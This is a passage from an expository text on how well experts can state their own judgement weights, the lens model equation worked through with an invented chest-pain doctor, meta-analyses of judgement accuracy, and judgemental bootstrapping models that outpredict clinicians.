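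Some experts' stated weights predict their ratings no better than equal weights do. Harries describes a study in which 89 doctors assessed patients with rheumatoid arthritis from ten cues. On average, the doctors' stated weights explained 39% of the variance in their ratings and equal weights explained 41%. Equal weights explained more of the variance for 49 of the 89 doctors. In most such comparisons, however, stated weights predict ratings better than equal weights do. When doctors assessed depression, their stated weights explained 49% of the variance and equal weights explained 25%.

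The evidence about stockbrokers is thin, although they are often mentioned in this context. In *Analyzing the Use of Information in Investment Decision Making*, Slovic, Fleissner and Bauman (1972) wanted to help investment analysts understand how they reach decisions. They told readers to treat their experiment as an illustration of the method because of limitations in the participants and the cases they judged.

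Harries asked British general practitioners how likely they would be to prescribe three kinds of treatment to hypothetical patients described by 13 cues. Thirty-three doctors considered drugs to lower cholesterol, 34 considered drugs to prevent migraine, and 12 considered hormone replacement therapy. On average, about four cues detectably influenced a doctor's answers, but the doctors rated many more as important.

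The doctors were more reliable when they said they ignored a cue than when they said they used it. Cues that a doctor rated as unimportant nearly always had small revealed weights, but those rated as important could have large or small ones.

The doctors also tended to overrate the same cues, which for the cholesterol drugs included high blood pressure, the patient's sex and a family history of heart disease. They correctly identified the most important cue for two treatments, cholesterol level for the cholesterol drugs and frequency of attacks for the migraine treatment. Frequency of attacks was also the cue whose importance they most clearly understated.

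The correlation between these doctors' stated and revealed weights averaged between 0.6 and 0.75 for both the cholesterol and the migraine decisions. Harries called this moderate self-insight, which seems fair. Many psychologists have described similar results as poor because they compared them with perfect agreement.

### Asking in other ways

The 100-point method forces judges to take points from one cue to give more to another. Researchers have also asked people to rate each cue separately, compare cues in pairs or divide a pie chart into slices. *Testing the Reliability of Weight Elicitation Methods* (Bottomley, Doyle and Green, 2000) reports that dividing points and rating cues separately produce very different profiles of weights, although the two methods may look similar.

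The choice seems to matter less for predicting ratings. In 1975, Cook and Stewart had university staff and graduate students judge 50 financial aid applications with three cues each and 50 graduate school applications with seven cues each. They tested seven ways of stating weights, each with a different group of 16 to 29 people. The table uses figures collected by Harries to show how much of the variance in the ratings the stated weights explained, with the figure for a fitted model in brackets.

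| How people stated their weights | Three cues | Seven cues |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing 100 points | 75% (79%) | 58% (73%) |
| Rating each cue on a scale up to 100 | 76% (82%) | 49% (69%) |
| Comparing cues in pairs | 72% (82%) | 49% (71%) |
| Giving a moderate cue 100 points and the others in proportion | 74% (81%) | 54% (69%) |
| Estimating how often each cue made a difference in 50 cases | 75% (82%) | 55% (76%) |
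| Giving a likely judgement for each level of a cue, then dividing 100 points | 72% (81%) | 50% (67%) |
| Rating the importance of each level of each cue | 75% (83%) | 52% (70%) |

No method was clearly better than the others, and with such small groups the differences could easily be due to chance. The number of cues mattered much more. With three cues, stated weights did almost as well as the fitted models, but with seven they did 15 to 22 points worse.

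Even that gap is probably overstated, because the models were tested on the same ratings used to fit them. A seven-cue model that explains 70% of the variance in 50 ratings should explain only about 59% in new ones. Overfitting could therefore account for more than half of the gap.

How well stated weights match revealed weights may also depend on when people are asked to state them. In Harries' collection of studies, the average correlation between the two ranges from 0.20 to about 0.73. *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (Reilly and Doherty, 1992) reports the highest figure, from students judging potential room-mates. The lowest comes from Reilly and Doherty's 1989 study, in which 40 students judged 115 jobs described by 19 cues. The correlation averaged 0.20 when students stated their weights before judging the jobs and 0.44 when they stated them afterwards. People may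 not know how they will weigh 19 cues until they have tried it, so researchers should ask for the weights after the ratings.

### What experts may be describing

When experts rate how important each fact is, they might be reporting which facts they look at. Harries and colleagues (2000) tested this in *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*. They gave 30 general practitioners a computer task that hid each fact about a patient until the doctor asked for it. The doctors' importance ratings closely matched the facts they chose to see, but not the facts that influenced their prescriptions.

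A doctor might check every patient's blood pressure but let it change the decision only when it is dangerously high. Blood pressure would then take up a lot of the doctor's attention but explain little of the variation in the decisions. A doctor who gave it 20 points would overstate its average influence but describe fairly well what they were thinking about.

Medical training could also explain the match. Doctors who have learned that family history is a risk factor for heart disease will look it up and call it important, whether or not it affects their prescriptions. Harries found support for both explanations. The doctors' stated policies were also more alike than their revealed policies, as one would expect if they were partly repeating what they had all been taught.

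The word "important" is also ambiguous. A doctor may call smoking important because it greatly increases the risk of heart disease, even if it has little effect on whether the doctor prescribes a particular drug. Some of the general practitioners said they withheld cholesterol drugs from smokers to persuade them to quit. For these doctors, smoking makes treatment more urgent but is also a reason to withhold the drug. The two effects could largely cancel out, leaving smoking with a revealed weight close to zero even though the doctor had considered it carefully.

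Experts may also know which cues matter more without being able to put numbers on the differences. Harries checked this by comparing only the order of the cues. The rank correlations averaged 0.59 for cholesterol drugs and 0.64 for migraine, so difficulty with numbers was not the whole problem. But these figures probably understate what the doctors knew. When only about four of thirteen cues have a detectable effect, the order of the other nine in the fitted model is largely chance, so doctors could not be expected to state it correctly.

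### Recognising one's own policy

Because people find it difficult to put numbers on their weights, Reilly and Doherty asked students to recognize their policies instead. They showed the students the captured policies of everyone in the study and asked them to find their own, then did the same with the stated policies. In both the 1989 and 1992 studies, students picked out their own captured policies far more often than expected by chance. Many of them evidently knew something about their weights that their stated points had not shown.

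The general practitioners also did better than chance when Harries and colleagues gave 32 of them a similar task. They recognised their stated policies no better than the policies the researchers had estimated from their prescriptions, even though they had produced the stated ones themselves.

This tie may mean that the doctors knew their real policies as well as they knew their stated ones. They may also have forgotten what they had said, since Harries reports an average delay of ten months, or the stated policies may have been too similar to tell apart. In three of the four versions of Reilly and Doherty's 1992 experiment, students recognised their stated policies better than their captured ones, but some may have remembered an unusual number they had given.

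A doctor could also recognise her captured policy in a set of bar charts by knowing only that she pays more attention to family history than her colleagues do. This may be why recognition had little relation to how accurately doctors stated their weights. For cholesterol drugs, stated and revealed weights correlated at 0.68 on average among doctors who recognised their policy, compared with 0.63 among those who didn't. For migraine, the figures were 0.72 and 0.69. Neither difference was statistically significant.

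In a 1992 study by Balzer and colleagues, people's judgements improved when they learned how the cues related to the criterion, but showing them the weights revealed by their own judgements added nothing. This could mean that people already knew their own weights, but it could equally mean that they didn't know what to do with the information.

### When the model is wrong

A mismatch can also be the researcher's fault. The psychologist Tim Rakow argued in 2014 that it may come from fitting the wrong model or asking in the wrong format. The invented doctor who looks at the ECG first, and considers pain only if the ECG is normal, illustrates both problems. A weighted sum fitted to this doctor's ratings gives the ECG 75 points out of 100 and pain 25. But the doctor can't express the rule in points, because the importance of pain depends on the ECG. If the doctor settles for 50 and 50, a researcher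 will conclude that the doctor has poor self-insight, even though the doctor knows the rule exactly.

The use of a linear model doesn't seem to explain why the general practitioners overrated cues. Harries tested this explanation and rejected it. Doctors whose ratings fitted a weighted sum well also overrated cues. Other researchers let experts describe their policies in interviews or as sets of rules, and the experts still mentioned cues that had no detectable effect on their judgements.

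People's weights can also change during a study, which a single regression does not show. Lagnado, Newell and colleagues (2006), in *Insight and strategy in multiple-cue learning*, ran three experiments in which people learned to make predictions from four cues. They used new measures of self-insight and tracked each person's learning with "rolling" regressions, which are fitted to a moving window of judgements instead of the whole session. The participants accurately described both the task and their own way of judging, although earlier researchers had claimed that people could do such tasks well without knowing how.

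### Choosing homes and films

The strongest evidence for good self-insight comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. They criticised earlier work for assuming that everyone used a weighted sum and for relying mostly on small samples of students. They recruited American adults online to match the population in age, race and gender.

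Each participant made 100 choices between two options described in a table by nine attributes. In two of the studies, the options were hypothetical homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In another, the options were real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen. Participants had to wait seven seconds before each choice. The instructions told them to pay attention to how they were choosing, but didn't mention that they would have to describe it later.

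Morris and colleagues then fitted six models to each person's choices. One was the usual weighted sum. The others used combinations of three shortcuts: choosing by a single attribute, giving equal weight to every attribute that counts, and considering only which option is better on an attribute, not by how much. The weighted sum best described only 40% of the participants. In simulations, the procedure identified the right shortcuts for more than 80% of artificial decision-makers and recovered their weights almost perfectly.

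Participants rated on a 100-point scale how much they had cared about each attribute. They also ticked the attributes they had cared about, named the one they had used most, and said whether each shortcut described what they had done.

| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the analysis | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
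| The same, without people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| The same, for each person's top three attributes only | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| People who correctly reported all three shortcuts | 35% | 36% | 47% |

About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, compared with 15% of those choosing films. Someone who looks only at size can get a correlation of 1.0 by saying so. But leaving these people out lowers the average correlation by only about 0.05, so they don't account for most of the accuracy. People could also score well by knowing which attributes they had ignored. The results for the top three attributes show that they knew more than that, although a correlation based on three numbers is very unreliable for any one person.

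People knew less about their method than about their weights. They reported all three shortcuts correctly two to three times as often as they would have by guessing (about 17%), but more than half got at least one wrong.

Two features of the analysis may have made the reports look more accurate. Morris and colleagues excluded between 16% and 22% of the people they recruited, including those who failed questions about the instructions or gave incoherent answers about which attributes they liked. They also used each person's choices to decide how much to rely on each format of self-report. If the choices suggested that someone had used a single attribute, the answer to "which one?" counted most. This was a sensible response to Rakow's criticism, but it made the reported weights partly dependent on the choices. They found broadly similar results when they combined the answers in other ways.

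### Knowing or guessing

An expert could report their weights accurately without introspection. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in a 1977 paper that people explain their behaviour largely by working out what would plausibly have caused it, much as an outsider would. Someone who has chosen the larger home 90 times out of 100 could infer from those choices alone that size mattered.

To test this, Morris and colleagues recruited observers, showed each one all 100 choices made by one earlier participant, and paid them according to how accurately they described that person's weights and method. The original participants had received no bonus for accuracy. The observers' average correlation was about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, compared with 0.80 and 0.57 for the original participants.

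The observers' scores show how much people can infer from the choices alone. The additional accuracy must come from something else, and introspection is the obvious explanation. But people might also remember from past experience that they hate small kitchens, which an observer couldn't know. Morris and colleagues think this probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate. Observers who resembled their partner in age, race and other characteristics were also no more accurate than other observers.

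If an expert's stated weights are right, a developer can use them without knowing whether they come from introspection or inference. The distinction matters more when the expert hasn't yet judged any cases, because there are no choices to infer the weights from.

The results surprised other researchers. Morris and colleagues described the study of homes to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average correlation. Their average prediction was 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted a higher figure. Senior academics were furthest off, at 0.32. The group was much better at predicting how many people would report all three shortcuts correctly, with an average guess of 36%.

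Accuracy varied widely between individuals, from perfect to worse than chance. Morris and colleagues gave participants many questionnaires and tests, including a scale on which people rate their own capacity for insight, but none reliably predicted who would be accurate. Someone studying a single expert therefore can't assume that the expert's accuracy is close to average, or find out by asking how self-aware the expert feels.

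### From tenants to doctors

These results may not carry over to experts who are estimating a fact. Someone choosing a home can decide to care about quiet streets and then act on it, so the weight they state may be the rule they followed. The invented doctor can't decide how strongly smoking predicts a heart attack, and has instead absorbed such relationships from training and many past patients. When asked for weights, the doctor can also repeat the textbook answer about what ought to matter, which someone choosing a home doesn't have.

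Long practice may make self-reports worse. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who studied what people can say about their own thinking, argued that people can't report on skills that have become automatic. For example, a doctor who has judged chest pain for twenty years may recognise an urgent case at a glance. The participants in Morris and colleagues' studies had an unfamiliar task and instructions to watch themselves doing it. Lagnado and colleagues' participants made predictions instead of expressing preferences, which is closer to what doctors do, but they had learned the task in the laboratory.

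Morris and colleagues also warn that people may be less aware of what influences them when the attributes aren't laid out in a table. This is a smaller concern for policy capturing, where the cases often come in tables, than for research on how doctors weigh the same facts on a ward. People may also be unable or unwilling to report some influences, such as an applicant's ethnicity.

The measured difference between experts and lay people is smaller than one would expect from these arguments. The general practitioners' correlations for cholesterol drugs and migraine were below those for homes but above the 0.57 for films. The comparison is loose because the studies differed in their cues, models and questions, but it gives little reason to think that doctors are much worse than other people at describing their own judgements. The correlations for homes may be very high in large part because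 many people chose homes in a simple way.

### Which weights predict new judgements

A developer who wants to predict an expert's future ratings can use the weights the expert states or fit a model. Harries reports that in three studies by Doherty and his colleagues, captured weights predicted people's judgements of new cases better than stated weights did. In the room-mate study, Reilly and Doherty estimated the captured weights from 70 of each student's 100 judgements and tested both sets on the other 30, so the captured weights' advantage can't be due only to overfitting.

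For the invented doctor, the stated weights explain at most 61% of the variance in a new round of ratings, while a model fitted to 32 earlier ratings explains about 71%. More ratings would further improve the captured weights, but the stated weights would stay the same unless the doctor reconsidered them.

Stated weights are more useful when ratings are scarce. Multilevel models move an expert's estimated weights towards a group average. A researcher with only one expert could move them towards the stated weights instead, using a few extra cases to decide how far. Stated weights are also the only evidence about facts that never varied in the vignettes. For example, if every invented patient had a normal oxygen level, the researcher can't use the ratings to estimate how much weight the expert gives it.

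## Measuring an expert's accuracy with the lens model equation

Captured weights describe how an expert judges but don't measure the expert's accuracy. A doctor can apply one rule to every case, describe that rule correctly and still be wrong about who is ill. To measure accuracy, researchers need cases with known outcomes. They usually use the correlation between the expert's ratings and the outcomes, written ra. The lens model equation splits this correlation into parts, so researchers can tell whether an expert's errors come from the wrong weights, inconsistency or uninformative cues.

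### Deriving the equation

Suppose the invented doctor also rates several hundred emergency department patients, and a later scan measures how blocked each patient's narrowest heart artery is, from 0% to 100%. This percentage is the criterion. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the four cues are uncorrelated among these patients and that half of the patients have the more worrying level of each cue.

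The researcher fits two regressions to the same patients. One predicts the ratings from the cues and recovers the doctor's rule. The other predicts the blockage from the same cues:

predicted rating = 50 + 15 × pain + 10 × ECG + 4 × age + 1 × smoking

predicted blockage = 50 + 6 × pain + 12 × ECG + 6 × age + 4 × smoking

Every actual rating or blockage is a prediction plus a residual. The covariance between ratings and blockages therefore has four parts: predictions with predictions, residuals with residuals, and each set of predictions with the other set's residuals. The last two parts are zero because least-squares regression leaves residuals that are uncorrelated with every cue, and so with the predictions, which are weighted sums of the cues.

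Now express the ratings and the blockages in standard deviations. The predicted blockages then have a standard deviation of Re, the multiple correlation between the cues and the outcome, and their residuals have one of √(1 − Re²). The same holds for the ratings, with Rs in place of Re. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, so

ra = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

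G is the correlation between the two sets of predictions, and C is the correlation between the two sets of residuals. With uncorrelated cues of equal spread, G depends only on the weights:

G = (15×6 + 10×12 + 4×6 + 1×4) / √(342 × 232) = 0.84

The numbers under the square root are the sums of the squared weights in each regression. The doctor's consistency, Rs, is 0.87 as before. If Re is 0.70 and C is 0.10, the first term of the equation is 0.51 and the second is 0.04, so the doctor's accuracy is 0.55.

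Yes-or-no judgements need a longer equation. The residuals of a logistic regression are uncorrelated with the cues but not necessarily with the other model's probabilities, which are nonlinear functions of the cues, so the two terms that vanished above can be nonzero. *The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses' risk assessment judgements* uses a version of the equation with three residual terms to analyse nurses' decisions about whether patients were at risk.

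### What low values mean

| Term | What a low value looks like | Remedy | The invented doctor's accuracy, now 0.55, if the remedy works |
|---|---|---|---|
| G, knowledge | The doctor gives pain more weight than the ECG, although the ECG predicts blockage better | Teach the doctor how the cues relate to the outcome | 0.64 if G rises from 0.84 to 1 |
| Rs, consistency | Patients with the same four facts get quite different ratings | Average repeated ratings, shorten sessions or use a fitted model | 0.58 if Rs rises from 0.87 to 0.95 |
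| Re, task predictability | Patients with the same four facts turn out to have quite different arteries | Add better information, such as a blood test | 0.65 if Re rises from 0.70 to 0.85 |

This doctor would gain little from being more careful. Correcting the weights or adding a good test would help about three times as much.

Whether an expert has done badly depends partly on how predictable the task is. In the 1955 inkblot study, the clinicians' median accuracy was 0.47, and Dhami and Mumpower report that the best weighted sum of the four most useful Rorschach scores reached only 0.48. The clinicians were doing about as well as anyone could have done by weighting and adding those four scores, so further training in how to weight them would have improved their accuracy very little.

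Hammond and his colleagues first used the equation in 1964, to reanalyse another Rorschach study. Grebstein had compared clinicians with three levels of experience and concluded that experience didn't improve their estimates of IQ. The reanalysis found that the groups were about equally consistent, but that the more experienced clinicians had a higher G. If the other terms are equal, a higher G means greater accuracy, so the two conclusions are compatible only if the gain in accuracy was too small for Grebstein to detect. That is plausible, since *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) lists only ten clinicians and five students in the study.

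A high G doesn't guarantee that an expert weights the cues sensibly. Suppose the two blood markers correlate at 0.9, but only the second predicts blockage. A doctor who goes only by the first still has a G of 0.9, but will be wrong about the patients in whom the markers differ.

Low consistency (Rs) can also have more than one cause. A doctor who gives steady answers to repeated cases but has a low Rs is probably following a rule that the weighted sum misses, so the researcher should change the model rather than correct the doctor. Someone who is still learning will also have a low Rs, because the regression fits one set of weights to a rule that changed along the way. *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* (Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber, 2026) criticises the equation because it can't show when a person's use of the cues changed, and proposes a model that uses choices and response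 times to track learning instead.

The equation also misses errors that don't affect correlation. If the doctor rated every patient 20 points too high, ra would stay the same. Karelaia and Hogarth add that the equation treats errors in both directions as equally serious, which is a poor assumption when one error wastes a hospital bed and the other sends home a patient with a blocked artery. Tom Stewart combined the equation with a score from weather forecasting that penalises ratings for being too high or too spread out.

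### Knowledge outside the weighted sum

C is positive when the doctor gives higher ratings than the fitted rule predicts to patients whose arteries are worse than the cues predict. The doctor may have noticed something the researcher left out, such as grey, sweaty skin. Or the doctor may be combining the four cues in a valid way that isn't additive, for example by giving an extra-high rating when pressing pain occurs with an abnormal ECG, if the two together really do indicate worse arteries than their separate effects add up to.

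The researcher can test the second explanation by adding a pain × ECG column to both regressions and seeing whether C falls. They can test the first by having the doctor rate written versions of the same patients that contain only the four facts. Any remaining C can't come from the patients' skin. A high C is therefore a reason to improve the model rather than retrain the doctor. A negative C does point to a problem with the doctor, who is reacting to something misleading.

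Re is an upper limit on accuracy only when C is zero, although Dhami and Mumpower describe it simply as an upper limit. The inkblot clinicians exceeded it when they could also read what the patients had said about the inkblots. Their median correlation with IQ rose from 0.47 to 0.64, well above the Re of 0.48 for the four scores.

C is usually small in published studies. It averaged 0.05 in the working paper by Karelaia and Hogarth, but that figure is partly an assumption, because they entered zero for the many experimental papers that didn't report C. They thought this reasonable given how the experimenters had generated the outcomes. C averaged 0.03 when researchers gave judges the cue values and 0.13 when judges had to work out the values themselves, as a doctor does at the bedside. The second group probably picked up information that the researchers never recorded.

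### How accurate people are

Karelaia and Hogarth's meta-analysis, published in 2008, covers 249 task environments from 86 papers. A task environment is one set of cases with one set of cues and outcomes. Mean accuracy was 0.56. The breakdown below comes from the 2007 working paper, which used a slightly different sample of 259 environments. Some rows add up to fewer than 259 because the original papers didn't always report the details.

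| Tasks | Number | ra | G | Re | Rs | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 259 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Two cues | 69 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Three cues | 90 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| More than three cues | 97 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| Laboratory | 208 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| Field | 48 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.09 |
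| Novices | 200 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.03 |
| Some training | 29 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.09 |
| Experts | 27 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| No practice during the study | 67 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.09 |
| Practice during the study | 186 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.03 |

Karelaia and Hogarth call the overall correlation of 0.55 fairly high. It means that the judgements share about 30% of their variance with the outcomes. Most of the studies used laboratory tasks in which people practised on a few cues, so the correlation of 0.44 for tasks without practice is a better guide to what a researcher will find when working professionals rate cases.

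When tasks had more than three cues, people matched their weights to the task less well but were no less consistent. Among these tasks, accuracy was higher when judges had to find or interpret the cue values themselves (0.62) than when researchers supplied them (0.46). Judges who found or interpreted the values were less consistent, but their weights matched the task better. The lower accuracy with supplied values is a concern for policy capturing, which nearly always supplies them, although the two kinds of task surely differed in other ways too.

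Accuracy was about the same in the laboratory and in the field. The lower G in field studies seems to come from the number of cues, since every field study had more than three but only a quarter of the laboratory studies did. Among tasks with more than three cues, the difference in G was no longer significant, and people were more consistent in field studies (0.84) than in laboratory studies (0.78).

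Berndt Brehmer argued in 1976 that people become less consistent in unpredictable tasks because they keep changing their rule in the hope of doing better. This would reduce their accuracy beyond the effect of the missing information. Task predictability and consistency correlated at 0.52 in the field studies but were unrelated in the laboratory.

### Experts and novices

The experts and novices were judging different things, so the experts' low average doesn't show that expertise is useless. The experts' tasks were less predictable and had a larger C. After adjusting for both, Karelaia and Hogarth found no detectable difference between experts and novices in accuracy or in G, but the experts were more consistent.

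Adjusting for predictability is fair, but adjusting for C is questionable. C includes any advantage experts gain by noticing what the researcher left out, so the adjustment removes that advantage. It would be more accurate to say only that experts show no clear advantage in weighting the cues that researchers chose to measure.

Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, describe the published version of Karelaia and Hogarth's work as finding that expertise went with lower accuracy. In the working paper, the difference wasn't significant. Kaufmann and colleagues' own averages were similar for experts (0.37) and students (0.40). Experts did better in education (0.57 against 0.33) and students did better in business (0.63 against 0.36), but the tasks differed. One group of students forecast sales with a correlation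 of 0.98, while 38 professional analysts predicted share returns with a correlation of 0.12. Only one of the studies gave experts and students the same tasks, and it had just two experts and two students.

### Which feedback helps

Researchers have tried three main kinds of feedback: telling people the outcome after each case, showing them the cue weights inferred from their own judgements, and telling them how the cues relate to the outcome (*task information*). In the environments with practice, accuracy rose from 0.41 by an average of 0.18 over about a hundred cases. Karelaia and Hogarth then used regression to separate the effect of each kind of feedback from differences in starting accuracy and in the tasks.

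Task information increased the product of G and Rs by about 0.1 more than practice without it. Feedback about outcomes or about people's own weights had no detectable effect. The same regressions found no significant effect of task information on accuracy itself, which weakens the evidence for it. However, experiments that directly compared kinds of feedback also support task information. In 1965, Todd and Hammond gave people eight blocks of 25 cases. Those who learned after each block how accurate they had been, how they had used the cues and how the cues related to the outcome became more accurate than those who learned only the outcomes. The 1992 study by Balzer and colleagues suggests that the information about the task produced most of the benefit.

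A doctor learns little from the outcomes of individual cases. Suppose the invented doctor rates a patient with pressing pain at 80, and the scan finds clear arteries. A weighted sum of the four cues explains only about half of the variation in blockage, so one surprise is very weak evidence about whether the doctor gives pain too much weight. A doctor who changes the rule after every such surprise will only become less consistent. A table showing how often patients with and without pressing pain had blocked arteries would be far more useful, and a hospital could compile one from its records.

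### Differences between fields

Kaufmann and colleagues left out all studies with feedback or practice, because professionals seldom get reliable feedback at work. The remaining 31 studies covered 49 tasks and 1,055 judges. Average accuracy was 0.39.

| Field | Tasks | Average accuracy | After correcting for measurement error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 14 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Education | 4 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
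| Medicine | 10 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Other | 12 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Business | 9 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| All | 49 | 0.39 | 0.45 |

The correction in the last column rests on the fact that random error in either measurement lowers a correlation. In its simplest form,

corrected ra = ra / √(reliability of the ratings × reliability of the outcome measure)

For medical studies that didn't report how reliable the ratings were, Kaufmann and colleagues used a reliability of 0.73. Correcting for this raises an accuracy of 0.40 to 0.47 if the outcome measure is perfectly reliable.

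Correcting for errors in the outcome measure makes sense, because a doctor isn't to blame for a faulty scan. Correcting for errors in the ratings instead estimates how accurate the doctor would be without random inconsistency. But patients are treated according to the ratings the doctor actually gives, so the uncorrected figure is the relevant one for them. Kaufmann and colleagues argue that the uncorrected averages underestimate true accuracy, but this is true only if inconsistency doesn't count as inaccuracy.

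The ranking of fields is fragile. Nearly half of the judges in the medical studies came from one study of intensive care. When Kaufmann and colleagues adjusted for possible unpublished studies, the corrected figure for business fell from 0.55 to 0.22, though they warn that the adjustment is unreliable when studies vary this much. Accuracy also varies more within fields than between them. In medicine, three pathologists judged the severity of Hodgkin's disease from 193 biopsy slides, and their judgements had a correlation of about zero with how long the patients survived. Clinical psychologists who judged patients' intelligence from their records reached 0.63. Weather forecasters, who come under "other", reached 0.96 for temperature and a little over 0.7 for rain and snow.

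Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that psychologists' low accuracy comes from a lack of knowledge. In the four studies of experts, three on predicting violence and one on lie detection, Re was 0.80 and Rs was 0.85, but G was only 0.17. These figures suggest that the outcomes were predictable and the experts were consistent, but used the wrong weights. However, the violence studies are too small to support that interpretation. Two of them had 40 patients and 19 cues. If all 19 cues went into the regression, Re would be about 0.7 even if none of them were related to violence. The "right" weights would then be mostly noise, and nobody could have matched them. The experts' accuracy was poor, at 0.10 on average, but that may be because violence was hard to predict from those cues.

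### When nobody knows the outcome

The researcher needs outcomes to calculate ra, G, Re and C. Invented or altered cases have no known outcomes, so the researcher can calculate only Rs, which measures consistency. A doctor could be perfectly consistent and still base urgency ratings on an irrelevant detail about the patient.

Without outcomes, a researcher can still measure agreement between experts. The same equation works with a second doctor's ratings in place of the blockage. G then compares the two doctors' rules, and each doctor has an Rs. Raw agreement can understate how similar the rules are. If two doctors use the same rule, each with a consistency of 0.87, and their errors are unrelated, their ratings will correlate at only 0.87 × 0.87, or about 0.75. If the ratings instead correlate at 0.60, G is about 0.80, so the rules differ. Discussing the cues might bring the rules closer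 together, but it wouldn't make either doctor more consistent.

However, doctors can agree without being accurate. If both doctors learned from the same textbook to give pain too much weight, G between them will be high and neither will notice the mistake. Some studies in the meta-analyses measure accuracy against an expert's opinion. In one, 13 doctors judged the severity of heart failure in 30 patient profiles, and their "accuracy" of 0.62 was their correlation with one other doctor's judgement. In another, 40 general practitioners deciding whether to prescribe an antidepressant scored 0.53 against an expert on the guidelines. Both figures measure agreement with the chosen expert, who may have been wrong.

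## When a model of the expert predicts better than the expert

Even without data on outcomes, a researcher can remove the random error from a doctor's ratings, and so make them more accurate, by fitting a model to the ratings and using its predictions instead. Psychologists call this *judgemental bootstrapping*. It is unrelated to the statistical resampling technique called bootstrapping.

A formula that imitates a doctor can predict better than the doctor. Goldberg explained that boredom, tiredness and illness lead clinicians to rate identical cases differently, and that such errors can only lower their accuracy. A regression on many ratings averages out most of these errors and keeps the weight the clinician gives to each piece of information. Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, says these models apply an expert's rules consistently, and cites three studies in which they improved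 companies' production decisions. Neural networks can outperform the people who labelled their training data for much the same reason.

### The model's advantage as a formula

The lens model equation gives the doctor's accuracy as

ra = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

The model's predictions are weighted sums of the cues, so they can't correlate with the part of the outcome that the cues leave unexplained. Their correlation with the outcome is therefore just G × Re. Subtracting the doctor's accuracy from this gives

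model's advantage = G × Re × (1 − Rs) − C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

Inconsistency lowers the doctor's accuracy by G × Re × (1 − Rs), a loss the model avoids. The term with C is the accuracy the doctor gains from valid knowledge that the model's weighted sum leaves out.

The invented doctor has a G of 0.84, an Re of 0.70, an Rs of 0.87 and a C of 0.10. The model recovers 0.08 and loses 0.04, so its accuracy is 0.59 compared with the doctor's 0.55, a small gain. If the doctor and the model each picked out the half of the patients with the worse arteries, the model would classify one or two more patients in every 100 correctly.

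The doctor would need a C above 0.22 to beat the model. If C were 0.17, the average for experts in Karelaia and Hogarth's collection, the model's advantage would shrink to less than 0.02. These figures also depend on the researcher knowing the doctor's weights exactly. Estimating them from 32 ratings would lower the model's accuracy to about 0.58. With only 16 ratings, it would fall to about 0.57, and more than half of the gain would be lost.

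### Models of judges and models of outcomes

An *actuarial* model is also a weighted sum of the cues, but researchers fit it to known outcomes instead of to anyone's ratings. In the invented example, the formula for predicted blockage is an actuarial model, and its accuracy is 0.70, compared with 0.59 for the model of the doctor.

Models of experts and formulas fitted to outcomes are easy to confuse because both tend to predict better than experts. Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* reviewed about 20 comparisons of clinicians with actuarial methods. *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972) reports that the clinicians never did better. Kaufmann and Wittmann begin their history of bootstrapping with Meehl's book, but the book is evidence for formulas fitted to outcomes. The studies relevant to ratings of invented patients are those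 that modelled judges, and they found much smaller gains.

### Goldberg's 29 clinicians

Goldberg tested bootstrapping on the 861 psychiatric patients whose personality profiles 29 clinicians had rated for psychosis. Each profile consisted of eleven scores from the MMPI questionnaire, and the criterion was whether the patient had been diagnosed as psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the scores to the ratings, without using the diagnoses. Clinicians believed that this diagnosis depended on patterns among the scores, which should have put a weighted sum at a disadvantage.

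On average, the clinicians' ratings correlated at 0.28 with the diagnoses and the models' predictions at 0.31. The model was ahead for 86% of the clinicians, and no clinician was ahead by much. The formula gives nearly the same gain from the study's averages:

0.68 × 0.46 × (1 − 0.77) − 0.08 × √(1 − 0.46²) × √(1 − 0.77²) = 0.072 − 0.045 = 0.027

When Goldberg fitted the models to only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they still predicted better than the experts in 72% of the comparisons.

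The patients came from seven hospitals and clinics, and the models did better on average than the clinicians at five of them. But in one group of 181 patients, the clinicians averaged 0.20 and their models 0.13. C was 0.19 in that group, so the clinicians were using valid information that their weighted sums left out. Replacing these clinicians with models because of the overall average would have made diagnoses less accurate.

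Using outcomes to build a formula improved prediction far more than bootstrapping did. An actuarial formula that added three of the scores and subtracted two others reached 0.44, which was 0.16 higher than the typical clinician.

### Averaging several experts

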